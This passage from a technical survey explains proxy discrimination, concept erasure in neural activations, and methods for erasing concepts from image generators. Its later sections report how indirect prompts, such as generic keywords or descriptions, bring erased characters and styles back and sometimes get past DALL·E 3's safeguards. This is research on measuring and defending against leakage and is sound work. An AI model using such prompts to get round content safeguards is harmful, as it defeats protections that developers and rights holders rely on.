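Yeom and colleagues define a component $C$ of a linear model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ as a sum of fractions of the model's terms. Its association with the protected trait is their squared correlation, and its influence is $\mathrm{Var}(C)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})$. A mixture of terms can be a proxy even when no single term is. In one example, the first term is too weakly associated with the trait to count as a proxy and the second has too little influence, but 70 per cent of the first plus all of the second passes both thresholds. Yeom and colleagues search for such mixtures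 by solving an optimisation problem, which a computer can do quickly. The fast version can raise false alarms, but if it finds no proxy above the thresholds, there is none.

After Pope and Sydnor's correction, the insurer's premium still depends on the river variable, whose squared correlation with membership is still 0.36. The river term accounts for all the variation in the premium, so its influence is 1. An auditor using this test with a low threshold for association would flag the corrected model as readily as the original, because the test doesn't account for why the river variable has its weight.

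Datta and colleagues assume that someone decides which proxy uses are acceptable. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt a variable that the business can justify, and they tried this on two law-enforcement datasets. In one, the strongest proxy became much weaker once they exempted a single variable, which suggests that this variable explained much of the problem.

### Intervening on a proxy

Correlations cannot show what would happen if someone changed the proxy. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by such a change. They write $do(P=p)$ for an intervention that sets the proxy to $p$ and leaves its causes alone. A prediction $R$ is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution is the same for every value:

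$$\Pr(R \mid do(P=p)) = \Pr(R \mid do(P=p'))$$

Names are among their examples of proxies. Suppose $P$ is how strongly an applicant's name suggests a minority background $S$, and $X$ is the length of the gaps in the applicant's career. Earlier employers passed over people with such names, so the name itself lengthens the gaps:

$$P = S + N_P, \qquad X = S + 0.5P + N_X$$

The $N$ terms are independent noise. An employer computes a risk score $R = w_P P + w_X X$. Substituting for $X$ gives

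$$R = (w_P + 0.5\,w_X)\,P + w_X\,(S + N_X)$$

The name has no effect on the score if $w_P = -0.5\,w_X$. An employer that gives career gaps a weight of 4 must therefore give the name a weight of −2 to cancel the name's effect through the gaps. If the employer deletes the name from the data instead, $w_P$ becomes zero and the name still affects the score through the gaps. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out the proxy is enough to remove its effect if it has no causal path to the remaining features.

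The 0.5 has to be the causal effect of the name. If $S$ and $N_P$ have equal variance, an ordinary regression of $X$ on $P$ gives a slope of 1, because $S$ affects both and the regression omits it. An employer who used that slope would overcorrect, so omitted-variable bias can distort the repair as well as the original model.

The repaired score still depends on $S$ through the gaps. This is acceptable from what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, which allows any influence of the trait that doesn't pass through a proxy. From the sceptical viewpoint, every influence of the trait is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable" that people accept as fair. Their example is Berkeley admissions, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable sees no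 discrimination in that difference.

A correction from the sceptical viewpoint generally needs $S$ as an input, as Pope and Sydnor's remedy does, or else must discard useful features. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that one cannot always tell from data alone whether a predictor has this problem, because two different causal structures can produce exactly the same statistics.

Tschantz finds their definition too narrow because it requires a proxy to be an effect of the protected trait. He gives the example of an employer that tries to avoid workers with high health costs by selecting people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both lower health costs and willingness to gather carts, but neither of these causes the other.

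### Removing a concept from activations

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Information about a concept such as gender or horses is usually spread over many of these numbers, rather than kept in a separate column. Researchers have developed methods for editing activations so that nobody can predict a chosen label from them. They also call this concept erasure, even if the network isn't a generative model.

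*LEACE* (2023) solves the problem exactly for linear predictors, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Let $X$ be the vector of activations and $Z$ the label. $X$ *linearly guards* $Z$ if no linear predictor of $Z$ from $X$ has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss function, including the ones usually used to train classifiers. The paper proves that $X$ linearly guards $Z$ exactly when every component of $X$ has zero covariance with every component of $Z$, or equivalently, when all the classes have the same average activations.

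A linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on the average activations of that class. If all classes have the same average activations, they also have the same average output. With a convex loss, any variation around that average cannot lower the loss.

Many edits reduce the covariance to zero, including one that sets all activations to zero. LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, in mean square:

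$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ "whitens" the activations, rescaling and mixing them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $\Pi$ projects the whitened activations onto the directions that covary with $Z$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from the original activations.

A case with two activations makes this concrete. Let $Z$ be +1 for texts about women and −1 for texts about men, in equal numbers. The first activation responds to gender and somewhat to how formal the text is, while the second responds only to formality. Both have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Their covariances with $Z$ are

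$$\Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{and the formula gives} \qquad r(x_1,x_2) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_2,\; x_2\right)$$

LEACE keeps the second activation unchanged and replaces the first with the best linear prediction of it from the second. A text about a woman with activations (2, 2) and a text about a man with activations (0, 2) both become (1, 2). Setting the first activation to zero would also remove the covariance, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.5.

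The result is less tidy if the second activation responds to something that correlates with gender, such as nursing. If both activations have a covariance of 1 with $Z$ and everything else stays the same, the formula gives

$$r(x_1,x_2) = \left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2},\; \tfrac{x_2-x_1}{2}\right)$$

LEACE leaves only the difference between the activations. A linear predictor can recover just a quarter of the nursing activation's original variation from that difference. This loss is collateral damage, even though LEACE makes the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness.

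### What linear methods leave behind

A label can still be recoverable from activations that have zero covariance with it. Suppose activations for one class are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those for the other are at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard the label. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so it always identifies the class. Even a straight line can classify three of the four points correctly, because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy.

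Researchers had already found similar traces in real models. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, write that this kind of erasure began with attempts to remove gender from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. The early methods found a direction that separated male from female words and removed it. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found that gender could still be recovered from the associations between words. A stereotypically female word such as "nurse" no longer pointed in the female direction, but it was still close to other stereotypically female words. Those early methods were cruder than LEACE, but LEACE isn't designed to remove nonlinear traces either.

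Most modern networks are nonlinear and can use such traces, so later methods try to remove them. KRaM, a method by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, trains a network to move examples with the same label apart, until the distance between two examples is a poor guide to whether they share a label. It also keeps the overall volume of the activations roughly constant. Otherwise, the groups could spread out and remain separable, or the method could squeeze all the examples together and erase everything else along with the label. The researchers also check how many of each example's nearest neighbours stay the same after the edit.

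Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) observe in *MANCE* that real inputs produce activations in only a small part of the available space. Their method trains a nonlinear classifier to predict the label and calculates which change to an activation would most reduce the evidence for that label. It then keeps only the part of the change that follows the directions in which nearby natural examples vary. It repeats this many times and retrains the classifier every eight rounds, since a new classifier may detect traces that the old one missed. In 119 test settings, including 13 language models, adding these steps to earlier methods consistently reduced how well classifiers could recover the label. The best version applies LEACE first.

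A classifier's failure to predict the label is weak evidence that the label has been removed, because a different classifier might succeed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions for complete removal. One network turns the activations $X$ into an edited version, and a second network reconstructs $X$ from the edited version and the label $C$. If the edited version is statistically independent of $C$ and the reconstruction is perfect, nothing can recover the label from it and all the other information survives. Training on a finite sample only approximates these conditions. In tests on short biographies, the method removed gender while keeping a person's profession more predictable than earlier methods did.

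The guarantee assumes that the information to keep, $U$, is independent of the label $C$. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised, and explain that without it perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible. If the edited activations revealed a person's profession exactly, and profession predicted gender, then the edited activations would predict gender too. Information theory gives the minimum loss for any edited version $E$ that is independent of $C$:

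$$I(E;U) \le H(U) - I(U;C)$$

Here $I$ is the information that two variables share, in bits. Erasing $C$ removes at least as much information about $U$ as $U$ shares with $C$. For example, if $C$ is gender and $U$ is one of two equally common professions, one 80 per cent female and the other 20 per cent, erasing gender removes at least about 0.28 of the 1 bit that identifies the profession. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small departures from independence did correspondingly little damage.

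### Proxy discrimination and leakage

Leakage in an image model has much the same mathematics as omitted-variable bias. Let $z$ record whether a picture contains a horse. For a prompt that doesn't mention horses, the model's distribution over pictures is

$$\Pr(\text{picture} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z \Pr(\text{picture} \mid \text{prompt}, z)\,\Pr(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

This has the same form as the price an insurer charges when it doesn't know its customers' protected trait. For "a jockey at the racetrack", the second factor makes a horse very likely. Editing the word "horse" doesn't change that factor, just as removing the race column from a bank's data doesn't change the link between postcode and race.

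The insurer's remedy only partly works for concept erasure. Applied literally, it would give horses the same probability under every prompt, so they would appear at their average rate even in pictures of teapots and kitchens. An insurer can set $S$ to any value that is the same for everybody, but concept erasure must set it to the absence of the horse. The model must then produce a jockey without a horse, and it may have seen few such pictures, whereas a bank that ignores race has plenty of applicants of each race in most postcodes to learn from.

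As in statistics, finding the proxies in a generative model requires access to the forbidden variable. To find out which prompts still produce horses, a developer needs something that recognises horses, such as a classifier, a set of labelled pictures or the original model. The developer can delete it after the edit.

A protected trait can influence loan decisions without showing up in the approval rates. Concept erasure aims to change the output, so anyone can see when it fails. A computation inside the network that represents horses but never affects a picture is harmless unless someone later finds a way to use it.

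It's easier to experiment on an image model than on people. Nobody can change an applicant's race and rerun their life, so Kilbertus and colleagues need a causal graph and assumptions about it. With an image model, a researcher can replace "jockey" with "cyclist", generate a hundred pictures from each prompt and count the horses. The word "jockey" and the horse are only correlated in the training data, because the scene in front of the camera led to both the caption and the photograph, but the word does cause the horse to appear when the model generates an image.

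The two-way association that Datta and colleagues require fits prompts badly. "Jockey" predicts a horse, but most pictures of horses have no jockey, so the word resembles the locker in Tschantz's gym. An internal activation would be closer to the locker room if "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" all raised it and it made the network draw a horse. That is a reason to edit the network's activations instead of listing words. LEACE and its successors could in principle remove the information about horses from such an activation, but donkeys and saddles correlate with horses, so the independence condition fails and some information about donkeys and saddles would be lost too.

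A bank's program also has a fixed list of inputs, so Yeom and colleagues can search every mixture of those inputs in a linear model and establish that no proxy exceeds their thresholds. An image model accepts any text, and its response to a combination of words need not be the sum of its responses to each word, as "videogame, plumber" showed. A researcher who tests a thousand indirect prompts and finds no horses has good evidence about prompts of that kind, but a different combination of words may still produce a horse.

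## How erasure methods for image models work

Nobody can test or train a model on every prompt that might produce a horse, so a developer who wants to erase horses starts with a list. The list may contain only the word "horse" or a few hundred prompts that include it, and the developer often adds a second list of things to preserve. An erasure method changes the model's response to the first list and tries to preserve its response to the second. Any change in its response to a prompt on neither list, such as "a jockey at the racetrack", is a side effect.

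### Fine-tuning against a name

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a short phrase $c$, such as "Van Gogh", and no pictures. A later version of their paper states the aim as a formula about pictures:

$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. The edited model should make a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$. The formula doesn't include the user's prompt, so it applies equally to a picture in Van Gogh's style prompted by "starry night" and one prompted by his name.

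To get something they can train on, Gandikota and colleagues rewrite $P(c \mid x)$ with Bayes' rule and take the gradient of the logarithm. A diffusion model's noise estimates are rescaled versions of such gradients, which leads to this training target:

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\big]$$

This is classifier-free guidance with a negative strength. Suppose the original network estimates 5 at one point of the picture without a prompt and 7 with "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the edited network learns to estimate 3 for "Van Gogh".

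Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy partly denoises a picture using the prompt $c$. The frozen copy then estimates the remaining noise twice, with and without $c$. The training program combines the two estimates as above and adjusts the trainable copy to match the result. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one picture each time.

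The second formula is much narrower than the first. Its left-hand side is the estimate for the prompt $c$, so training never measures the model's output for the prompt "starry night".

How far the erasure spreads beyond $c$ depends on which parameters the developer trains. Gandikota and colleagues report that ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention parameters, removes Van Gogh's style "specifically when his name is mentioned". ESD-u changes the other layers of the denoising network and also removes aspects of his style from many other artists' pictures. The researchers illustrate the difference with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other, helped form the car in both.

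They therefore recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears unrequested. ESD-u did best in their nudity test, where many prompts don't mention nudity. A training objective based on one phrase can therefore affect the output for other prompts, but the developer has little control over which ones. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses ESD-x in its comparisons because ESD-u can badly damage the remaining concepts.

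### Choosing a replacement

ESD moves the model away from the target without specifying what should appear instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023) replaces the target with an anchor, a broader or similar concept that the user chooses. For example, Grumpy Cat becomes a cat and R2D2 becomes a robot. Kumari et al. first tried making the model worse at denoising pictures of the target, but this gradually produced noisy images and damaged related concepts.

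To erase Grumpy Cat, they asked ChatGPT for 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and then inserted "Grumpy" into each prompt. The training program adds noise to one of these pictures and minimises

$$\big\| \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, \text{anchor prompt}) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, \text{target prompt}) \big\|$$

while holding the first estimate fixed. The model thus learns to treat "a cute little Grumpy Cat" like "a cute little cat". A second term keeps ordinary cats intact, since the target's name contains the word "cat". The procedure takes about five minutes per concept. For a painter, the anchor prompts describe paintings in general, and the target prompts add "in the style of" and the painter's name.

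Kumari and colleagues report that a model with Van Gogh ablated can still produce his *Starry Night* when the prompt is "starry night painting". They suggest ablating that phrase as well once someone discovers it.

To train a model to stop producing memorised images, which are near-copies of particular training pictures, the researchers used alternative prompts written by ChatGPT as anchors. Many of these prompts also produced the memorised image, so the researchers moved the three that did so most often to the list of targets and filtered the remaining copies out of the training pictures. On average, the share of close copies among images generated from the original prompts fell from 60.1 to 0.3 per cent.

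Some methods erase a concept without substituting another. The benchmark paper *EMMA* (2025) describes Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to push the attention scores for the target concept's tokens towards zero, so that it ignores them.

### Solving for the new parameters

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, UCE, that erases concepts without training. Cross-attention multiplies each token's embedding, the vector from the text encoder, by one matrix to get the token's key and by another to get its value. UCE calculates new versions of both matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

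The user supplies an erase list $E$, a replacement $r_e$ for each entry $e$, and a preserve list $P$ with entries $p$. The replacement for the artist Kelly McKernan might be "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. If $W_0$ is the old matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{e \in E} \| W e - W_0 r_e \|^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \| W p - W_0 p \|^2$$

The first sum gives each erased phrase the output of its replacement, and the second keeps the output of each preserved phrase as it was. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

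$$W = W_0 A B^{-1}, \qquad A = \sum_{e \in E} r_e\, e^{T} + \sum_{p \in P} p\,p^{T}, \qquad B = \sum_{e \in E} e\,e^{T} + \sum_{p \in P} p\,p^{T}$$

This takes a computer less than a minute. In one test, Gandikota and colleagues erased "French horn" and generated 500 pictures. A classifier recognised a French horn in none of them, compared with 99.6 per cent of the original model's pictures.

Saha and colleagues' erase set includes everything that falls under the target, whatever it is called, while UCE's erase list contains only the phrases someone typed in.

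### A worked example

Suppose embeddings consist of two numbers instead of several hundred. The developer erases "horse", at (1, 0), by giving it the output of a blank at (0, 0), and preserves "rider", at (0, 1). These two embeddings are at right angles and have length 1, so the matrix that UCE has to invert is the identity matrix. For any embedding $(x, y)$, the formula becomes

$$W \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = x\, W_0\, r_{\text{horse}} + y\, W_0 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

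The edit replaces the first component's contribution and keeps the second's. If "jockey" is at (0.6, 0.8) and on neither list, only the part of its output that comes from the 0.6 changes. "Racetrack", at (0, 1), has nothing in common with the name, so its output doesn't change.

Whether a horse then appears depends on how the old matrix used the second component. Suppose one number in the output is a "horse signal" that makes the network draw a horse, and the old matrix calculates it as $x + 0.5y$. The 0.5 is there because the training pictures often showed horses with riders and racetracks. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer notices the leak and adds "jockey" to the erase list, with the same blank as its replacement.

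| Phrase | Embedding | Original signal | After erasing "horse" | After erasing "horse" and "jockey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| rider (preserved) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| jockey | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| racetrack | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

"Jockey" starts with as strong a horse signal as "horse" and keeps 40 per cent of it after the first edit. The edit's objective is still zero, the best possible value, because both listed phrases have exactly the outputs that the developer asked for. The preserve list also protects the leak, because it requires the model to keep its whole response to "rider", which includes a tendency to draw horses.

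One should therefore expect such an edit to leak. It changes an unlisted phrase only to the extent that the phrase's embedding resembles those of the listed phrases, and a proxy can be strongly associated with horses in pictures without having an embedding close to that of "horse". Real models also have other routes to the target. UCE leaves the self-attention layers unchanged, and these can still complete a horse under a rider once the picture starts to look like one.

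The example leaves out the preservation term that Gandikota and colleagues add for every axis of the embedding space so that the matrix always has an inverse. Including these terms in the example would weaken the edit and let "jockey" keep more of its horse signal.

### Preserved phrases that still move

The last column of the table also shows damage to "rider", which was on the preserve list. A matrix row with only two numbers now has to fit three phrases, so least squares gives only an approximate fit. A theorem in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes when this happens. If a preserved embedding is similar enough to the target's, by a measure that takes all the listed embeddings into account, its output must move by at least a fixed fraction of the distance the target's output moves.

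Zhang and colleagues prevent this by allowing only changes to the matrix that leave every preserved embedding's output unchanged. This constraint is one of the two projections in the title. The other, optional projection builds the replacement by keeping the part of the target's embedding that lies in the space spanned by a set of safe concepts. Both steps have exact solutions, and the edit takes seconds.

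In the worked example, this method would hold "rider" and "racetrack" at 0.5, as it would hold any phrase whose embedding is a combination of preserved ones at its original value. If "rider" and "racetrack" were the safe concepts, the replacement for "jockey" would be (0, 0.8), which has a horse signal of 0.4. Adding "jockey" to the erase list would then achieve nothing. The method's guarantee for listed phrases is exact, but it covers all of their associations, including unwanted ones.

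### Cleaning up the rest of the prompt

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *MACE* that erasing a name can fail even when the prompt contains it. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embeddings of the other words in "a photo of a puppy" carry some information about the puppy. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's, the model still produced a puppy.

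MACE (mass concept erasure) first applies a closed-form edit, much like UCE's, to the words around the target concept's name. If the target is "airplane" and the replacement is "sky", every other word in a prompt containing "airplane" gets the key and value it would have if the prompt said "sky" instead. The word "airplane" itself keeps its old key and value during this step.

The second step deals with the target's name. The original model generates eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program marks the target in each one. Training then reduces the attention from those regions to the target's tokens. It changes only a LoRA, a small add-on to the matrices, and concentrates on the late stages of denoising, because early on a portrait of the actor Paul Walker could still become a portrait of anyone, and changes at that stage could also affect other people called Paul. Each target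 gets its own LoRA, and another closed-form calculation merges up to 100 of them into one set of matrices.

Lu and colleagues come closer to addressing proxies than ESD or UCE do, because they edit the words around the name. But they take those words from prompts that contain the name. "Jockey" has a different embedding in "a jockey on a horse" than in "a jockey at the racetrack", so the edit affects the second prompt only to the extent that the two embeddings are similar.

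### An adapter that responds to the name

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leave the original matrices as they are and add a small correction to each layer's output:

$$y = W x + (v_{\text{reg}}^{T} x)\, v_{\text{sig}}$$

The vector $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the correction, and $v_{\text{reg}}$ determines how strongly it applies to the input $x$. This is called a semi-permeable membrane (SPM). It adds about 0.05 per cent to the model's size, and a developer can plug it into other models derived from the same original without retraining. The training target resembles ESD's, but uses a chosen surrogate concept in place of the empty prompt.

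A second part of the training objective protects everything else. The program draws random embeddings, favouring those unlike the target's, and trains the adapter to leave the model's response to them unchanged. This avoids writing a preserve list by hand, but it has the same drawback that "rider" illustrated in the worked example. If the embedding of "racetrack" is unlike that of "horse", training tends to preserve the old response to "racetrack", including any horses.

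When someone uses the model, a gate sets the adapter's overall strength according to the prompt $p$:

$$\gamma(p) = \max\big(s_f(p),\, s_t(p)\big)$$

The first score, $s_f$, is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the target's name. The second, $s_t$, is the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues added $s_t$ because $s_f$ alone was too low in obvious cases. For example, "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has an $s_f$ of only 0.46 for "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so $s_t$ is 1 and the adapter runs at full strength. If the user deleted "in the style of Van Gogh", $s_t$ would fall to 0 and the strength would then depend on $s_f$, which would probably be below 0.46.

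### Intervening during generation

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD, 2022) changes no parameters and adds a second kind of guidance. The developer describes the unwanted concept in words. At each step, the network makes an additional noise estimate for this description, and the program uses it to steer the picture away from the concept. The correction applies only to the parts of the estimate where the user's prompt would otherwise move the picture towards the concept.

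SLD depends less on the wording of the prompt than ESD-x or UCE do. The developer still has to describe the target in words, but SLD compares estimates for the half-finished picture under any prompt, so in principle it can respond to a horse that "jockey" has introduced. Whether it does depends on how well the correction for "horse" matches how the jockey's horse is emerging.

SAFREE (2025) modifies the prompt's embeddings. According to Wang and colleagues, it projects the tokens away from a subspace that represents the target concept and adjusts the filter so that the picture still matches the rest of the prompt. In the worked example, a simple projection of this kind would change "jockey" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). The horse signal would be 0.4, the same as after the UCE edit, because the projection removes the direction of the name but leaves the jockey's other associations in place.

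SAeUron, also from 2025, works on activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable. The method switches off the features associated with the target during image generation. Wang and colleagues found that indirect prompts still produced horses after this erasure. The method would block such prompts if "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" all used the same features as "horse".

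### Flow models such as FLUX

Some newer image models lack parts that these methods edit. FLUX, for example, is a flow-matching model. Its network estimates a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move, whereas Stable Diffusion's network estimates noise.

ESD can be adapted to flow models without much difficulty, because developers can apply the same negative guidance to velocities. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an existing method that does this and also suppresses attention to the tokens in the target's name. It also describes another existing method, DVE, which treats the concept as a direction in the velocity field and needs no training. Zhang and colleagues applied their double projections to FLUX and several versions of Stable Diffusion.

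*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any model that has linear cross-attention projections. According to the paper, MACE does not apply to autoregressive models because it relies on the denoising schedule of diffusion models.

### Autoregressive image models

An autoregressive image model predicts one token after another, as a language model does, but each token stands for a small patch of the picture. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with one such model, Janus-Pro, in which a language model handles both the prompt and the picture and there is no separate cross-attention to edit. When they applied ESD to it directly, parts of the pictures broke down, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts with the word "naked".

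They attribute this partly to the language model, which distinguishes between related words more finely than CLIP does, so an edit to one word spreads less to its aliases. If that is right, better text encoders make erasure by name less effective.

Fan and colleagues' method trains on pairs of prompts, one with the target and one with a surrogate, and adds up the error over groups of neighbouring patches. It ignores groups with a small error, on the assumption that they have little to do with the target. Several language models write the prompts, and image classifiers filter them. The filter discards a pair if the surrogate prompt still produces the target, because that prompt would be a bad training example. Such prompts are also indirect prompts that leak the target, and Kumari and colleagues moved some prompts of this kind to the target list instead of discarding them.

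Other autoregressive models, such as Infinity and HunyuanImage-3.0, first predict a coarse version of the whole picture and then add detail at finer scales. Errors at the coarse scales affect everything that follows, so ESD can ruin the picture. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the places where a concept enters. The method runs prompts such as "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" and measures how much the name's tokens contribute to each position in the picture, at each layer and scale. It then intervenes only at the top 5 per cent of these places. One version swaps in the text of a neutral prompt about "a person" during generation, and the other fine-tunes the model at those places.

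A detector found 211 nude body parts in the pictures Infinity made from 4,703 test prompts, many of which don't mention nudity. The swap reduced that number to 55, and fine-tuning reduced it to 75. Locating a concept by its name can therefore reduce indirect leakage considerably, though a good deal remains. Jiang and colleagues also adapted MACE to these models for comparison, so MACE's reliance on diffusion was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

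### What the methods of 2026 change

Much recent work makes edits smaller or easier to combine. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a UCE-style calculation until most of the edited matrix is zero. Like UCE, it takes phrases to erase, phrases to guide them to, and phrases to preserve. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) deals with requests that arrive one after another, where each new edit can disturb earlier ones. Its experiments include ESD, concept ablation and UCE, all from 2023, and RECE, which repeatedly searches for embeddings that still produce the target and erases them too.

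These changes help with collateral damage and long lists of targets, but do little about words missing from those lists. Wang and colleagues observe that even the more robust fine-tuning methods still largely define erasure through target tokens, prompts or small sets of parameters.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) departs further from ESD by treating erasure in flow models as reward optimisation, which trains the model to produce outputs that score highly. A score for the finished picture can penalise a horse no matter which words produced it, so this approach could match the first of ESD's two formulas better than ESD's own training does. But the training pictures still have to be generated from some set of prompts, and a proxy that never occurs in those prompts is not penalised.

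## Evidence that erased image concepts return through other words

A researcher can measure leakage by running the same indirect prompt through the original model and the edited one, then comparing how readily each produces the target concept. Several well-known results come only from original models, so they show that generic words can produce a protected character but not how erasure would change that.

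### Characters from descriptive words

He and colleagues tested five image generators and one video generator, all unedited, on 50 copyrighted characters from films, animation and video games, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. Most of their figures are for Playground v2.5, a public image model. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, to classify whether each result showed the character, which it did with 82.5 per cent accuracy.

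About 60 per cent of the 50 characters appeared when the prompt named them. About 48 per cent still appeared when the prompt was instead a description of about 60 words, written by GPT-4, that covered the character's looks but left out the name. Omitting the name therefore prevented only about six characters from appearing.

Many of these long descriptions are closer to aliases than to proxies. A paragraph that mentions a red cap, a bushy moustache and blue overalls describes almost no one but Mario. "Videogame, plumber" could describe many invented characters, but the models still drew Mario.

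To find short triggers of this kind, He and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest words for each character and then compared several ways of ranking them. One ranking uses the image model's text encoder, $g$, to measure how similar a word $w$ is to the character's name $C$:

$$s(w) = \frac{g(C)\cdot g(w)}{\|g(C)\|\,\|g(w)\|}$$

Another method measures how often the word appears with the name in LAION's captions or in one of three text-only collections. As a baseline, the researchers also asked a language model to list keywords.

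Choosing the words that appear most often with a character's name in LAION's captions worked best for most numbers of keywords. Five words chosen this way produced almost as many characters as the 60-word descriptions, and 20 words produced more. He and colleagues think this is because image models commonly learn from captions like LAION's. Text-only collections show which words appear with the name, but not which ones describe the picture.

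Caption counts were usually a better guide than embedding similarity, so some strong triggers probably have embeddings that are not especially close to the name. An edit like UCE's would barely weaken those triggers. Similarity still mattered somewhat. When the researchers generated 100 descriptions of each character, the descriptions most similar to the names produced 24 characters and the least similar produced 16.

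Small misspellings of a name generally failed to produce the character, so two generic words can be a more reliable prompt for a character like Mario than his name with one wrong letter.

### Safeguards around an unedited model

He and colleagues also tested safeguards for developers who can't change the model. In prompt rewriting, which DALL·E 3 uses, a language model turns the user's request into a longer prompt that is supposed to avoid copyrighted content. The researchers imitated this with GPT-4, and the number of named characters that appeared fell from about 30 to 14.

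Their rewritten prompt for "Mario" shows why the number didn't fall further. It describes a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with "a bushy mustache and a red cap". The rewriting removes the name but adds words that can produce Mario without it. Rewritten prompts that failed contained on average 0.67 of the character's top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that succeeded.

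A negative prompt describes what should be absent from the picture. During classifier-free guidance it replaces the blank prompt, so the program pushes the picture away from that description. With rewritten prompts, using the character's name as a negative prompt reduced the count from 14 to about 8. Adding five LAION keywords reduced it to 5, and adding another five chosen by embedding similarity reduced it to about 4. Without the name, the ten keywords and the phrase "copyrighted character" reduced the count to 7, so they worked about as well as the name alone.

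The pictures still matched the general request, for instance by showing a cartoon mouse when the user had asked for Mickey Mouse. The score for this rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.81. The full combination also reduced the count from 33 to about 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the early versions, and from 28 to 11 on the video generator.

These results assume that the system has already identified which character to put in the negative prompt. An indirect prompt doesn't name the character, so He and colleagues discuss possible detectors separately. They also found that some long descriptions got past DALL·E 3's own safeguards. They warn that someone who unintentionally produces a character with generic keywords may still face legal liability.

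### Styles from the subjects of paintings

Fuchi and Takagi made their picture of a starry night with a model from which they had erased Van Gogh's style using SPM, the adapter that responds to the target's name. The picture comes from their benchmark, EraseEval, in which they applied 11 erasure methods to 18 concepts: six objects, four artists' styles, four items of copyrighted content and four celebrities.

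For most concepts, GPT-4o wrote prompts that left out the target's name, and the researchers chose prompts that made the unedited model produce the target. They ran these prompts through each edited model and compared the new pictures with the originals. The score is the similarity between the two, but it drops to zero if both an image-captioning model and a separate detector find the target in the new picture. Even a perfect erasure would change the picture and score below 1, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the pictures leaked.

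When the prompt named the artist, every method averaged between 0.93 and 0.98 on a similar score for styles. With indirect prompts, nine of the 11 methods averaged between 0.18 and 0.33. The other two, Receler and SDD, reached 0.42 and 0.58, but SDD had damaged the model so badly that it scored zero for the quality of unrelated pictures.

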